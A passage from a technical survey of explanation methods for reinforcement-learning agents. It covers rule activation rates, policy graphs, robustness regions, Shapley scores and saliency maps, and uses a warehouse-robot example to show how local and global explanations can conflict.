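Veronese and colleagues describe the activation rate as a sign of how well the rules match the agent's behaviour. However, it counts only the states in which the agent took the action and leaves out those in which the rules derive the action but the agent did something else. The activation rate is the same fraction as the weight w₁ in the experiments of Terra and colleagues. The robot's recharging and waiting sentences both have an activation rate of 100 percent. "I always recharge", "I always wait" and "I always go forward" would also have a rate of 100 percent, even though they conflict in every state.

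The syntactic and semantic distances differ when one compares the robot's usual three sentences with the exact set, in which it recharges only when the battery is low and the aisle is clear, and waits only when the battery is high and the aisle is blocked. The two sets give different conditions for recharging and waiting but the same condition for going forward, so the syntactic distance is 2/3. They derive the same action in 90 of the 100 states. In the other ten, the usual sentences derive both recharging and waiting, and the exact set derives nothing. If one counts only the derived actions, the semantic distance is 0.1.

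Neither distance shows whether a program contradicts itself. Two programs that each derive both "recharge" and "wait" in the same ten states would have a semantic distance of zero.

Veronese and colleagues tried the measures on three tasks:

In the intersection task, a car crosses a junction among other vehicles by speeding up, slowing down or keeping its speed. The activation rate was high for speeding up and slowing down but lower for keeping speed, which the car did in many different situations. The rules relied mostly on the distance to other vehicles and on whether any were crossing. During training, both measures of distance to the final set of rules slowly shrank, the semantic distance more steadily.

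In RWARE, two agents fetch requested shelves in a simulated warehouse, and each sees only a few cells around it. The activation rate of the rules rose from about 8 percent early in training to almost 30 percent at the end. Most of the increase came from picking up and putting down shelves, while the rates for moving and turning hardly changed. The semantic distance between the two agents' rules fell for every action except turning right, but the syntactic distance did not fall much. Liu found the opposite, with rules that overlapped and behaviour that differed.

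In Simple Adversary, two agents try to keep an opponent away from a target. The partners' rules were almost as far apart semantically as either partner's were from the opponent's, probably because each partner guarded a different place. The activation rates for the opponent's upward and downward moves fell to zero, which Veronese and colleagues attribute to the opponent rarely moving vertically late in training.

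They also tested the final rules in harder versions of the last two tasks. In larger warehouses, the activation rates fell, but the rate for handling shelves stayed fairly high. In Simple Adversary, the rates changed less. These results suggest which rules might be worth reusing elsewhere, although a rule that fires too often would also keep a high rate.

It is unclear whether the 30 percent figure for RWARE is a sum or an average, because the paper defines the rate for a whole program as a sum over actions. Either way, the rules failed to derive most of the actions the agents took.

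Some of the printed rules also conflict. In RWARE, an agent carrying nothing should go forward under one rule if a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Under another rule, it should turn left if one requested shelf is within three cells to the north and a second is within two cells to the south. Both rules apply when there are requested shelves one cell to the north and two cells to the south. In Simple Adversary, one of the partners has a rule for moving down when the opponent is close to the south and another for moving left when the target is close to the west, and both conditions can be true at once.

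The learning procedure discourages such conflicts in the recorded states, because each example lists the actions that the rules should not derive. But the low activation rates show that the rules failed to reproduce many of the examples. It would be easy to check for conflicts by counting the states in which a program derives more than one action, since computing the semantic distance already requires a list of everything the program derives in each state.

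### How high a score has to be

If two statements name different actions and both have a precision of 1, they cannot both cover any of the states used to measure precision. If those states include every possible state, testing each statement separately is enough to rule out conflicts.

Slightly lower scores give a much weaker guarantee, particularly when one statement covers far fewer states than the other. Two statements that each cover 1,000 states with a precision of 95 percent can disagree in at most 100 states. But suppose that "I go forward when the battery is high" covers 1,000 states with a precision of 95 percent, and "I stop when a person is in the aisle" covers 50 states with a precision of 100 percent. All 50 may be among the exceptions to the first statement. The two statements would then contradict each other whenever a person stood in the aisle, yet average sufficiency would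 still be above 95 percent if each state were explained by the statement for the action the agent takes there.

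## Policy graphs and robustness regions: explanations built on groups of states

One way to try to avoid conflicts between statements is to sort the states into groups, with every state in exactly one group, and then explain the groups. A local explanation describes the group that a state belongs to. The global explanation is the full set of groups, often drawn as a policy graph, with a node for each group and arrows for the agent's moves between them. Whether this prevents a state from being given two actions depends on how a method forms the groups and how it describes them.

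### When a grouping preserves the policy

Write φ(s) for the group, or abstract state, that contains state s. A grouping preserves a deterministic policy π if, for all states s and s′,

φ(s) = φ(s′) implies π(s) = π(s′)

This means that the agent takes the same action in every state of a group, so a table with one action per group could replace the policy without changing the agent's behaviour. If each group's description also fits exactly the states in that group, the resulting statements are right in every state and cannot conflict.

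The warehouse robot's two predicates divide its states into four groups. These groups do not preserve the policy, because in the ten states with a low battery and a blocked aisle, the robot recharges in six and waits in four. Hayes and Shah group states into cells, and their sentences also depend on those cells preserving the policy.

Some useless groupings also satisfy the condition. Each state could have its own group, which would explain nothing. There could also be one group per action, but someone would still have to describe a group such as "all the states in which the agent waits".

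If the graph is also meant to predict where the agent goes next, it needs a second condition. Let P(t | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state t. For every group G, the sum

Σ_{t ∈ G} P(t | s, π(s))

has to be the same for all states s that share a group. Suppose the robot's 24 waiting states form one group, and the aisle is always clear one step later. The four robots with a low battery then recharge and the other 20 go forward. The first condition holds, since all 24 wait, but the second fails. The graph gives every waiting robot a 17 percent chance of recharging next, although the true chance is zero for 20 of them and 100 percent for the other four.

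Grouping states is an older idea than explaining policies. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) cites a 2006 overview of state abstraction by Li, Walsh and Littman. The methods in that overview give an agent a smaller problem to learn, so they usually group states before or during training. An explanation, however, needs groups that fit an already trained policy.

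### Abstract Policy Graphs

Topin and Veloso's algorithm starts from a trained policy, a record of transitions (a state, the action taken and the next state) and the value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state. Many training methods produce a value function anyway. The algorithm describes states by binary features and proceeds as follows:

1. Discard the transitions in which the agent took an action that the current policy would not take.
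2. Put the remaining states into one group per action.
3. Within each group, calculate how much each feature affects the value.
4. Find the group with the most important feature and split it in two by that feature.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no feature's importance exceeds a limit ε.

The importance of feature f in group c is the absolute size of

I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group in which the feature is 0 and 1, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states. The aisle was clear in 30 of the robot's 36 recharging states and blocked in six. If the average value is −4 with a clear aisle and −7 with a blocked one, the importance of the aisle is 3 × √(30/36 × 6/36), or about 1.12. With ε = 1, the algorithm would split the group. The battery has no importance here, because it is low in all 36 states.

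Once the groups are final, the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting. If 6 of a group's 24 transitions end in another group, the arrow to that group gets a probability of 25 percent. The running time grows with the square of the number of features and linearly with the number of transitions, so the algorithm takes much less time than Hayes and Shah's exponential-time search.

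A state's local explanation lists the features that the algorithm split on to reach the state's group, with their values. Among recorded states with the same action, the group contains exactly those with these values. Topin and Veloso conclude that the agent would treat the state differently if one of these features changed, but not if other features did.

Topin and Veloso tested this on PrereqWorld, a simulated production task they created. The agent has to make a particular item, and many items require others first. Making an item usually uses up its ingredients, and the agent loses one point at every step until it finishes the final item. A state records which items the agent has, so 15 items give 2¹⁵, or 32,768, states. For each setting, they generated 100 versions of the task and checked whether the explanation correctly classified every feature as important or unimportant in 1,000 states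 per version. Over 93 percent of the classifications were correct with transitions from 10 percent of the states, rising to 98.7 percent with transitions from 80 percent. They believe the errors occur because the algorithm chooses one split at a time.

The accuracy is hard to interpret because they do not report how many features were important. If only two of the 15 mattered in a typical state, an explanation that called every feature unimportant would be 87 percent accurate.

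The graphs also stayed small. As the tasks grew from 32 states to about a billion, the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. Predictions of later actions were consistently correct when making an item always had the same outcome. When ingredients were lost at random, accuracy fell steadily as the predictions reached further ahead. Topin and Veloso suspect that the cause is the averaging of transition probabilities within groups, which the second condition above is meant to make harmless.

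### Groups that are separate and descriptions that overlap

The "if and only if" holds only among states with the same action. For example, battery level determines whether the warehouse robot recharges or goes forward in a clear aisle. But all the recharging states have a low battery, so the algorithm never splits them by battery level. A list of its splits would therefore omit battery level, even though the agent uses it to choose the action.

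Topin and Veloso's program probably lists features that have the same value throughout a group, as well as the splits. In their example, it describes one group by two items that the agent must have before it can make the final item. A competent agent has both whenever it makes the final item, so the splitting would not pick them.

With that addition, if ε is too high for any split, the robot's recharging group gets the description "battery low" and its waiting group gets "aisle blocked", the two conflicting conditions from before. If ε is low enough for the algorithm to split both groups, "battery low and aisle blocked" appears under both recharging and waiting. In either case, no state is in two groups, because step 2 separated the states by action. But the descriptions overlap, so an operator who knows the description but not the action can't tell which group applies.

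Coarse predicates can cause this overlap, but it can also occur when the binary features describe the state completely. Suppose an agent turns left when two features are equal and right when they differ. Neither feature is constant among the left turns or the right turns. If the values are similar too, the algorithm makes no further splits, and both groups have an empty description.

Reading local explanations off one graph guarantees that two states in the same group get the same explanation, and that this explanation matches the global one. Explanations generated separately for each state have no such guarantee. One still has to compare the descriptions of different groups in pairs, as with any set of rules. And because the second stage of the algorithm compares values, a feature on the list may affect the agent's expected return without affecting its action. In the robot's recharging group,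 for example, the aisle can be "important" even if the robot would recharge regardless of the aisle.

### Groups whose members act differently

Some methods group states without separating the actions first. In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) present CAPS, a system that draws a policy graph and labels its groups in words. They note that grouping is straightforward if similar states share a policy or a value, but that this is not always the case.

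CAPS takes at most 500 recorded steps and clusters them with a decision tree. The tree learns to separate the real data points from artificial ones scattered evenly over the same space, so its end points enclose regions where the real data is dense. Cutting the tree at a lower height merges small groups into larger ones. CAPS chooses the height that minimises the sum of three terms:

- the error in the average value of each group as estimated from the graph's transitions
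- the average entropy of the actions in a group
- a penalty for each additional group

Entropy measures how mixed the actions are. It is −Σₐ pₐ log₂ pₐ, where pₐ is the share of the group's states with action a, and it is zero if all the states have the same action.

For the warehouse robot, the group with a low battery and a blocked aisle has an entropy of 0.97, and the other three groups have zero, so the average is 0.24. Merging all 40 low-battery states into a single group, with 36 recharging and 4 waiting, gives that group an entropy of 0.47 and lowers the average, now over three groups, to 0.16. The second grouping looks clearer and has fewer groups, but it no longer shows that the robot waits only when the aisle is blocked. Its average is lower because every group counts equally, whatever its size. When groups are weighted by their number of states, the first grouping has the lower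 average, 0.10 against 0.19.

CAPS labels a group with the predicates that are true in more than a set share of its states. It joins mutually exclusive predicates with "or". It joins other pairs with "and" if they are strongly correlated within the group and with "or" if not. The printed formula for the correlation is undefined when a predicate is true in every state of the group, although that is when "and" is safest. CAPS always gives some description, where Hayes and Shah's method may give none, but the description can be vague. For example, one CartPole label describes the cart as "either moving left or right".

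Labels become misleading when a group contains different actions. In the robot's merged low-battery group, the aisle is clear in 75 percent of the states. With a threshold of 70 percent and "and" as the connector, the label is "battery low and aisle clear", and the graph shows a 90 percent chance of recharging. But the robot recharges in all 30 states that fit this label. The other ten states in the group, where its action is uncertain, do not fit the label. A threshold of 20 percent gives "battery low and aisle either clear or blocked", which fits all 40 states. The 90 percent is then wrong for every state, because the chance of recharging is 100 percent with a clear aisle and 60 percent with a blocked one.

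The percentages in such a graph also do not show why the actions vary. In two groups of the CAPS graph for blackjack, the player's total is below 19 and the dealer's card is strong, and the player often stands but sometimes takes another card. The policy may choose at random, or it may always take a card on the lower totals in the group and always stand on the higher ones.

Liu and colleagues tested whether people could use the graphs. They recruited 163 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each one of three still images from Mountain Car, the task of rocking a car up a hill. Some saw no graph. The others saw a CAPS graph, one of Topin and Veloso's graphs, or a graph from an older method by Zahavy and colleagues, which illustrates its groups with pictures. The workers chose the group that matched the image, learned the correct group, and then chose the car's most likely next action.

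| Graph shown | Workers | Correct group (%) | Correct action (%) | Both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33 | – | 3 | – |
| Topin and Veloso's | 39 | 3 | 28 | 3 |
| Zahavy and colleagues' | 45 | 42 | 47 | 16 |
| CAPS | 46 | 78 | 87 | 70 |

The paper's abstract gives different figures, with 80 percent correct for CAPS and 10 percent for the next best method. Either way the difference is large, but much of it probably comes from CAPS's text labels, which the other two graphs lacked. Without labels, workers could hardly be expected to match an image to a node. The study shows that people need descriptions, but it gives little evidence about which way of forming the groups is best. It also used only three images, too few to show how often a label is wrong about other states in its group.

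In separate tests on five tasks, CAPS graphs predicted the agent's actions about as well as the other two kinds or better, except in Cliffworld, where the policy was so regular that Topin and Veloso's method could memorise the agent's action in each state.

### Grouping by where the policy leads

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) groups states by where the policy leads, deliberately allowing different actions within a group. One example is Four Rooms, an 11 by 11 grid with walls, doors and a goal in one corner. Grouping the squares by action, as a decision tree does, scatters those marked "up" and "right" over every room, and it is hard to say what the squares in each group have in common. The paper's method recovers the four rooms almost exactly and marks the doors as the places the agent heads for.

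The method first finds the most likely path between every pair of states under the policy. It gives each step from s to s′ a length of −log f(s, s′), where f(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, so the shortest path is the most probable one. The method then groups states that are well connected by these paths. A state that lies on many paths out of a group is more likely to join that group. Finally, the method picks a few "strategic states" in each group, favouring those on many outgoing paths and those far from one another. In Four Rooms, the strategic states are the doors.

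A room violates the first condition above because the agent goes up in some squares and right in others. The explanation "I am heading for the north door" does not contradict either action, since it names neither, but the reader has to work out the next step from the layout.

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, attach a number to this kind of statement. A person proposes a desire, such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and defines it by an action and the states in which that action would fulfil it. The agent's intention in state s is the probability, according to the policy graph, that it will fulfil the desire from there:

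I_d(s) = Σₚ P(p) · P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum runs over all paths p from s to a state where the agent could fulfil the desire, a_d is the action that fulfils it, and P(p) is the probability of the path. The method attributes an intention to the agent only if the sum reaches a chosen commitment threshold. Raising the threshold makes the attributions more reliable but explains less of the agent's behaviour.

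When the warehouse robot desires to recharge but has a low battery and a blocked aisle, the graph gives a 60 percent chance that it recharges at once and a 40 percent chance that it waits. If its battery is still low after waiting, it either finds the aisle clear and recharges or is back in the same situation. The probability that it eventually recharges is 1, so "I am going to recharge" is right in all 40 low-battery states, even though "I recharge now" is right in only 36. Describing outcomes instead of actions can remove a conflict without a finer predicate, although the operator still doesn't know whether the robot will move in the next few seconds.

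Luss and colleagues tested their explanations on people with technical backgrounds. They trained one agent to eat all the food in a small version of Pacman and another to hunt the ghost. Participants saw explanations of one of the agents and guessed which it was. The researchers received 37 responses and removed five as likely duplicates. Participants guessed correctly more often from strategic states than from a visual display of decision-tree rules (p = 0.01). They called fewer than 5 percent of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with over 25 percent of the decision-tree explanations. The researchers did not test whether participants could predict an agent's next action, which is a different skill from recognising its goal.

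Pacman has too many states to group them all, so the method considers only the states within eight moves of the one it explains. Each explanation therefore has its own groups, and the same state may be in different groups in the explanations of one moment of the game and the next. The method thus loses the guarantee that comes from a single global structure.

### Running the graph as an agent

A policy graph that gives one action per group is itself a policy, so it can control an agent. Terra and colleagues used their extracted rules this way. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier done so to check Hayes and Shah's method on CartPole. They recorded 2,000 runs of each trained agent, described the states with ten predicates and built a graph. A new agent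 then looked up its current combination of predicates in the graph and took the action that the original agent had taken most often for that combination.

At first, the pole fell or the cart left the track in many runs. Climent and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned that a leaning pole can be stable while the cart moves, and that the predicates could not express this. They added a "stuck" predicate, for leaning left or right, and the graph then performed competently. Reading the sentences would probably not have revealed the problem, because each sounded plausible.

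The printed definition of "stuck" can't be quite right, though. It applies when the pole is not upright, falling or stabilising, but every leaning pole that is rotating counts as either falling or stabilising. This leaves only leaning poles with a rotation speed of exactly zero, which would be very rare. The program probably used other limits.

Climent and colleagues trained 105 agents for different lengths of time and built a graph for each to compare their behaviour. A run succeeded if it lasted 200 steps.

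| Who chose the actions | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| original agent | 78.65 |
| policy graph | 78.16 |
| one of these two, at random in each step | 72.95 |
| original agent or a random action, at random in each step | 5.54 |
| random actions only | 0.00 |

The mixed agent in the third row is a useful control. If the graph's strategy worked as well as the original agent's but differed from it, switching between the two at every step might ruin play, much as random actions did for the original agent. The mixed agent did only slightly worse than either one alone, which suggests that the two strategies are compatible.

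The two agents still behave differently. When Climent and colleagues ran both from the same starting positions, the correlation between how much each moved the cart was only 0.26. For the speed and rotation of the pole, it was 0.55. They conclude that the explanations capture the general strategy but may not explain every run. Success is also a poor measure of how closely a graph resembles its agent, since the graphs of agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps succeeded more often than the agents themselves.

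*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) repeats the test in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. The ten predicates allow over 37 million combinations, so the graph agent often encounters one that was not recorded. When this happens, it uses a recorded combination that differs in only one predicate, or acts at random if there is none.

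The researchers tried a greedy version of the graph, which always takes the most frequent action in a group of states, and a stochastic version, which picks each action as often as the original agent did in that group. The greedy version scored higher than the original agent in two of the five kitchens, but it could not function in a kitchen with narrow corridors, where the stochastic version scored almost as well as the original. The researchers recommend the stochastic version for explanations because it resembled the original more consistently.

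This result matters for coherence because the greedy graph, which assigns exactly one action to each combination of predicates, is the coherent one. But suppose a robot that meets another in a corridor waits nine times out of ten and otherwise backs away. Its greedy summary is "I wait when another robot blocks the corridor", and two robots that followed this rule would wait for ever, because it omits the rare backing away that clears the corridor.

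Extra predicates also helped in kitchens where each cook could reach only some of the equipment and had to pass things over a counter. There, the graph agent did well only if its predicates included the partner's position.

### Regions around a single state

The methods so far build the groups from a record and derive local explanations from them. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, instead start from one state and ask how far it can be changed before the agent's action changes. Their method needs no record and no access to the network's weights, but it must be able to run the policy on any state.

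A person first describes the state by a list of factors. Some are numerical, such as a position, and others categorical, such as a colour. The distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| over numerical factors + (number of categorical factors that differ)

Two states are neighbours if the distance between them is the smallest possible, normally 1. The robustness region of a state s₀ contains every state reachable from s₀ by moving from neighbour to neighbour without the agent's action changing. A minimal counterfactual is one of the states closest to s₀ in which the agent chooses a different action than in s₀.

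Suppose the warehouse robot measures its battery in whole percentages and the aisle is clear or blocked. As before, in a blocked aisle it recharges below 15 percent and otherwise waits. In a clear aisle it recharges up to 30 percent and otherwise goes forward. Its battery is at 20 percent, the aisle is clear and it recharges. The search proceeds outwards from this state:

1. Take the next state in the queue and run the policy on it.
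2. If the action is still "recharge", add the state to the region and its unvisited neighbours to the end of the queue.
3. If the action is different, record the state as part of the boundary and go no further from there.
4. Stop when the queue is empty.

The region contains 46 states, with the battery at 0 to 30 percent when the aisle is clear and 0 to 14 percent when it is blocked. The boundary contains another 17. The minimal counterfactual is a battery at 20 percent with a blocked aisle, where the robot waits. The search finds the 15 percent threshold for a blocked aisle, which neither the word "low" nor thresholds chosen one feature at a time could reveal.

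The search finds all the minimal counterfactuals because it visits nearer states first. The policy chooses the original action in every state closer than the nearest counterfactual, so none of these states can stop the search from reaching a minimal counterfactual. This assumes that the policy accepts every combination of factors, including ones that could never occur.

The method runs the policy once for each state in the region and on its boundary, which takes 63 runs here. For larger problems, Elashkin and Grumberg offer a version that stops after checking every state at the first distance where the policy chooses a different action. This version takes four runs for the robot and returns all the minimal counterfactuals but only part of the region.

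### Why the regions cannot overlap

Under a deterministic policy, regions with different actions never overlap. Suppose the regions of two states s and t share a state u. By definition, the policy takes the same action in u as in s and as in t, so it takes the same action in s and t. Elashkin and Grumberg do not draw this conclusion from their definition.

If the regions of two states s and t have the same action and share a state u, they are the same region, since one can walk from s to u and on to t. Each state therefore belongs to exactly one region, and this grouping preserves the policy. The robot's 202 combinations of battery and aisle fall into three groups: 46 states in which it recharges, 86 in which it waits and 70 in which it goes forward. Here, exact local explanations add up to a coherent global one, which explanations drawn from a sample could not guarantee.

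Two difficulties remain. First, finding every region means running the policy on every state, which takes ten billion runs for five factors of 100 levels each. Second, a region is a list of states that someone still has to put into words. Describing the robot's recharging region by the range of each factor gives "battery up to 30 percent, aisle clear or blocked". This includes 16 states in which the robot waits, so the earlier conflict returns. An exact description also has to mention the 15 percent threshold, and regions in a real task may have far more complicated shapes.

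Elashkin and Grumberg tried the method on two small tasks. In Taxi, which has 500 states, a cab on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and takes them to a destination. They compared an agent before training, halfway through and at the end.

| Situation | Stage of training | Action | States in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| cab is at the passenger's location | untrained | north, into a wall | 9 |
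| | halfway | pick up | 3 |
| | trained | pick up | 3 |
| cab has to drive to the passenger | halfway | north, the wrong way | 1 |
| | trained | south | 125 |

The three states for picking up differ only in the destination, so the trained agent correctly ignores where the passenger wants to go while taking into account where the passenger is. Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that training shrinks the regions for actions that require precision and enlarges those for ordinary driving.

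The size of a region is therefore hard to interpret on its own. In the other task, where an agent walks to a goal in an empty room, they found a state with a region of only two and took it as a sign of brittleness, because moving the agent by one square made it turn instead of going forward. But a turn may be the right response to the new position, just as a cab should not try to pick up a passenger from the next square, so one has to check whether the new action makes sense. The size also depends on the chosen factors. Adding the agent's colour to the state description, with five possible colours that the policy ignores, would make every region five times as large.

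## Feature importance in single states and claims about the whole policy

Most of the explanations so far link a condition to an action, so we can check whether two of them conflict. Many local explanations instead score each part of the input by how much it influenced one decision. When the warehouse robot has a high battery charge and waits in front of a blocked aisle, such an explanation might give the aisle 0.61 and the battery 0.15. Readers can't tell from these scores what the robot would do in any other state, so two sets of scores can't contradict each other the way two rules can. But readers often infer a rule from them anyway, and that rule may be wrong.

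### How the scores work

If the state is an image, such as a video game frame, the scores form a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image to show which pixels most influence the decision. Saulières distinguishes three ways to compute one. Perturbation methods change part of the image and measure how much the network's output changes. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Attention methods use weights inside the network that determine how much each part of the image contributes.

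If the state consists of separate features, one can use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties have a majority and no party has one alone, so each gets a Shapley value of one third.

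For an explanation, the features are the players. Let F be the set of features and v(C) the probability of the action when only the features in C are known. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_{C ⊆ F∖{i}} [|C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|!] · (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C))

Feature i's score is the average change in probability when one learns that feature, over all the orders in which one could learn the features. The warehouse robot waited in 24 percent of its 100 recorded states. It waited in 80 percent of the states with a blocked aisle, in 33 percent of those with a high battery, and in all of those with both. In states with both, the aisle's score is ½(0.80 − 0.24) + ½(1 − 0.33) = 0.61, and the battery's is ½(0.33 − 0.24) + ½(1 − 0.80) = 0.15. The two scores add up to 0.76, the difference between 24 and 100 percent.

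| Battery | Aisle | Recorded states | Share in which the robot waited (%) | Battery's score for waiting | Aisle's score for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | blocked | 10 | 40 | −0.27 | +0.43 |
| low | clear | 30 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| high | blocked | 20 | 100 | +0.15 | +0.61 |
| high | clear | 40 | 0 | +0.05 | −0.29 |

Feature scores can also explain quantities other than the probability of an action. Beechey and colleagues separate behaviour (that probability) from outcomes (the total reward the agent can expect) and predictions (an estimate of that reward). *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same distinction. A low battery may make the robot more likely to recharge and also reduce the reward it can expect. The battery then has a positive score for behaviour and a negative one for outcomes, which is not a contradiction. Beechey and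 colleagues criticise earlier applications to agents because they often left unclear which quantity the scores explained. They support their approach with proofs and illustrative examples, but these do not show whether people draw the right conclusions from the scores.

The scores also depend on the method used to fill in the unknown features. One common method draws their values from cases that match the known features, as in the table. Another draws them from all cases. Suppose that, in the week when no robot with a low battery met a blocked aisle, such a robot would always have recharged there. When the robot waits with a high battery, the matching method gives the battery a score of only 0.06, because every recorded robot at a blocked aisle waited. The other method also runs the policy on the unrecorded combination of a low battery and a blocked aisle, which raises the battery's score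 to 0.17. A score can therefore miss a feature's influence when the sample lacks the relevant cases, just as a rule drawn from that sample can miss an exception.

### When two scores contradict each other

The battery has a score of +0.15 in one row of the table and −0.27 in another. Both are correct because they describe different states. In a blocked aisle, a high battery makes waiting more likely and a low one makes it less likely. Two claims of the form "when c holds, feature f makes action a more likely" (or less likely) conflict if they give opposite directions for the same feature and action and some possible state meets both conditions. For example, "when the aisle is blocked, the battery makes waiting less likely" conflicts with "when the battery is high, it makes waiting more likely". The table shows that the first claim is false for charged robots.

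Weakening the two original warehouse sentences to "a blocked aisle makes me more likely to wait" and "a low battery makes me more likely to recharge" makes them coherent by this definition. Both hold in every recorded state they cover, including the ten disputed ones, where the aisle's score is +0.43 for waiting and the battery's is +0.47 for recharging. But, as with the "only when" reading, they no longer predict which action the robot will take in those ten states.

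### Averages that cancel

Averaging a feature's scores from single states can hide its importance to the whole policy, because positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose there are only two states, equally common and both with a high battery. The robot waits in the state where the aisle is blocked and goes forward in the one where it is clear. Without knowing the state of the aisle, the chance of waiting is 50 percent. Learning that the aisle is blocked raises it to 100 percent, a score of +0.5, and learning that it is clear lowers it to zero, a score of −0.5. The aisle's average score is zero, the same as the battery's, although the action depends entirely on the aisle and not at all on the battery.

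The signed scores of both features also average to zero on the full record. This happens with every policy if one uses the matching method and averages over the same record. Learning a feature raises the estimated chance of waiting in some states and lowers it in others, but the average estimate stays at 24 percent. Linearity, one of the axioms that define Shapley values, implies that averaging the scores is the same as scoring the average game. In that game, every set of known features gives 24 percent, so every feature scores zero.

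Averaging the absolute scores avoids the cancellation. The aisle then gets 0.33 and the battery 0.10, which ranks them sensibly but does not show the direction of either feature's effect. Averaging the signed scores separately for each value of a feature does show the direction, with +0.55 for a blocked aisle and −0.24 for a clear one. This can still fail when features interact. Suppose an agent turns left when two features are equal and right when they differ, and all four combinations are equally common. Each feature's score for turning left is then +0.25 in half the states and −0.25 in the other half, and the scores cancel even within each value of the feature. A useful global claim then has to mention both features, so it again needs conditions, and those conditions have to be compared.

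### From heat maps to claims about Atari agents

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A well-known strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the top layers. A saliency map of a trained agent may highlight such a tunnel, but this does not by itself show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers reach such conclusions. In a set of 90 papers, they found 46 claims based on saliency maps, which came from 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver and "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

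To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. Researchers can then change the game and check whether the saliency changes as the claim implies. Saliency methods usually alter pixels, for instance by blurring a small area, which can produce images that the game never would. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, which provides versions of several Atari games whose state researchers can set directly. They tested three hypotheses with three kinds of saliency map, on agents that had learned to play Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man.

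To test the Breakout hypothesis, they shifted the bricks, including the tunnel, sideways. If the agent recognises tunnels, the tunnel should stay about equally salient wherever it is. It became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. Moving the ball and the paddle as well did not restore the original pattern, so the saliency depended heavily on location. This undermines the inference from the saliency map, but it does not prove that the agent ignores tunnels, because the experiment measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

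The second hypothesis was that the agent in Amidar used the displayed score to guide its route, since the score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The reward changed to different degrees, often because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score hardly changed. The displayed score did affect the agent, as the saliency map suggested, but the map could not show how the agent used the score or how much a false score would harm its performance.

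They also correlated the changes in reward with the changes in saliency. The text describes these correlations as insignificant for all but one of the changes to the score, but the appendix gives significant values for three of the four correlations with object-based saliency maps. The better argument is that the correlations were weak. The highest was 0.274, so changes in saliency accounted for at most about 8 percent of the variation in the changes in reward.

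The third hypothesis is that enemies in Amidar are more salient when they are close, because the agent has learned to avoid them. In maps based on blurring, all five enemies were somewhat more salient at shorter distances during ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five showed a significant effect, and it was weak. In object-based maps, one enemy followed the predicted pattern during ordinary play and another showed the opposite, but moving the enemies had no significant effect. A pattern that someone notices while watching the game may therefore have little to do with distance itself.

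None of the three hypotheses held up as stated. The study covers only two games, and Atrey and colleagues chose the hypotheses themselves, so it cannot show how many of the 46 published claims are false. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them.

The Breakout case resembles the conflict between a summary and a local explanation. The claim "I aim at tunnels" covers every state with a tunnel, but the maps used to support it came from only some of those states. A person who drew one general claim from the map before the move and another from the map after it could reach conflicting claims, even if each map were correct about its own frame.

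### Selected scenes with saliency maps

If the choice of states affects what people conclude, showing better states might help more than adding scores. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, tested both on Pac-Man agents. They used an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to select important scenes. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the expected reward of the best action and that of the second-best:

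I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − second-highestₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will receive after taking action a in state s. The algorithm also avoids selecting similar scenes. The result is a global explanation made of examples, from which viewers must work out the general rule.

The researchers trained three agents with different rewards. One received the normal game rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost ate it. They recruited 134 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them five short clips of each agent. The clips were either random or selected, and were shown with or without green saliency maps. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose the better player from each pair of agents. The object score in the table adds points for correct objects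 and subtracts points for wrong ones, across all three agents.

| Clips shown | Object score | Better agent chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| random | 1.50 | 54 |
| random, with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65 |
| selected | 2.50 | 70 |
| selected, with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71 |

Selecting the clips significantly improved the object scores, both with and without maps. It also helped participants choose the better agent, but this effect was significant only without maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve performance on either task, and with random clips the object score fell by half when maps were added. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got p = 0.965, so a test for harm would have given p of about 0.035. Nobody had planned that test, so the result is only a hint that scores for badly chosen states can mislead.

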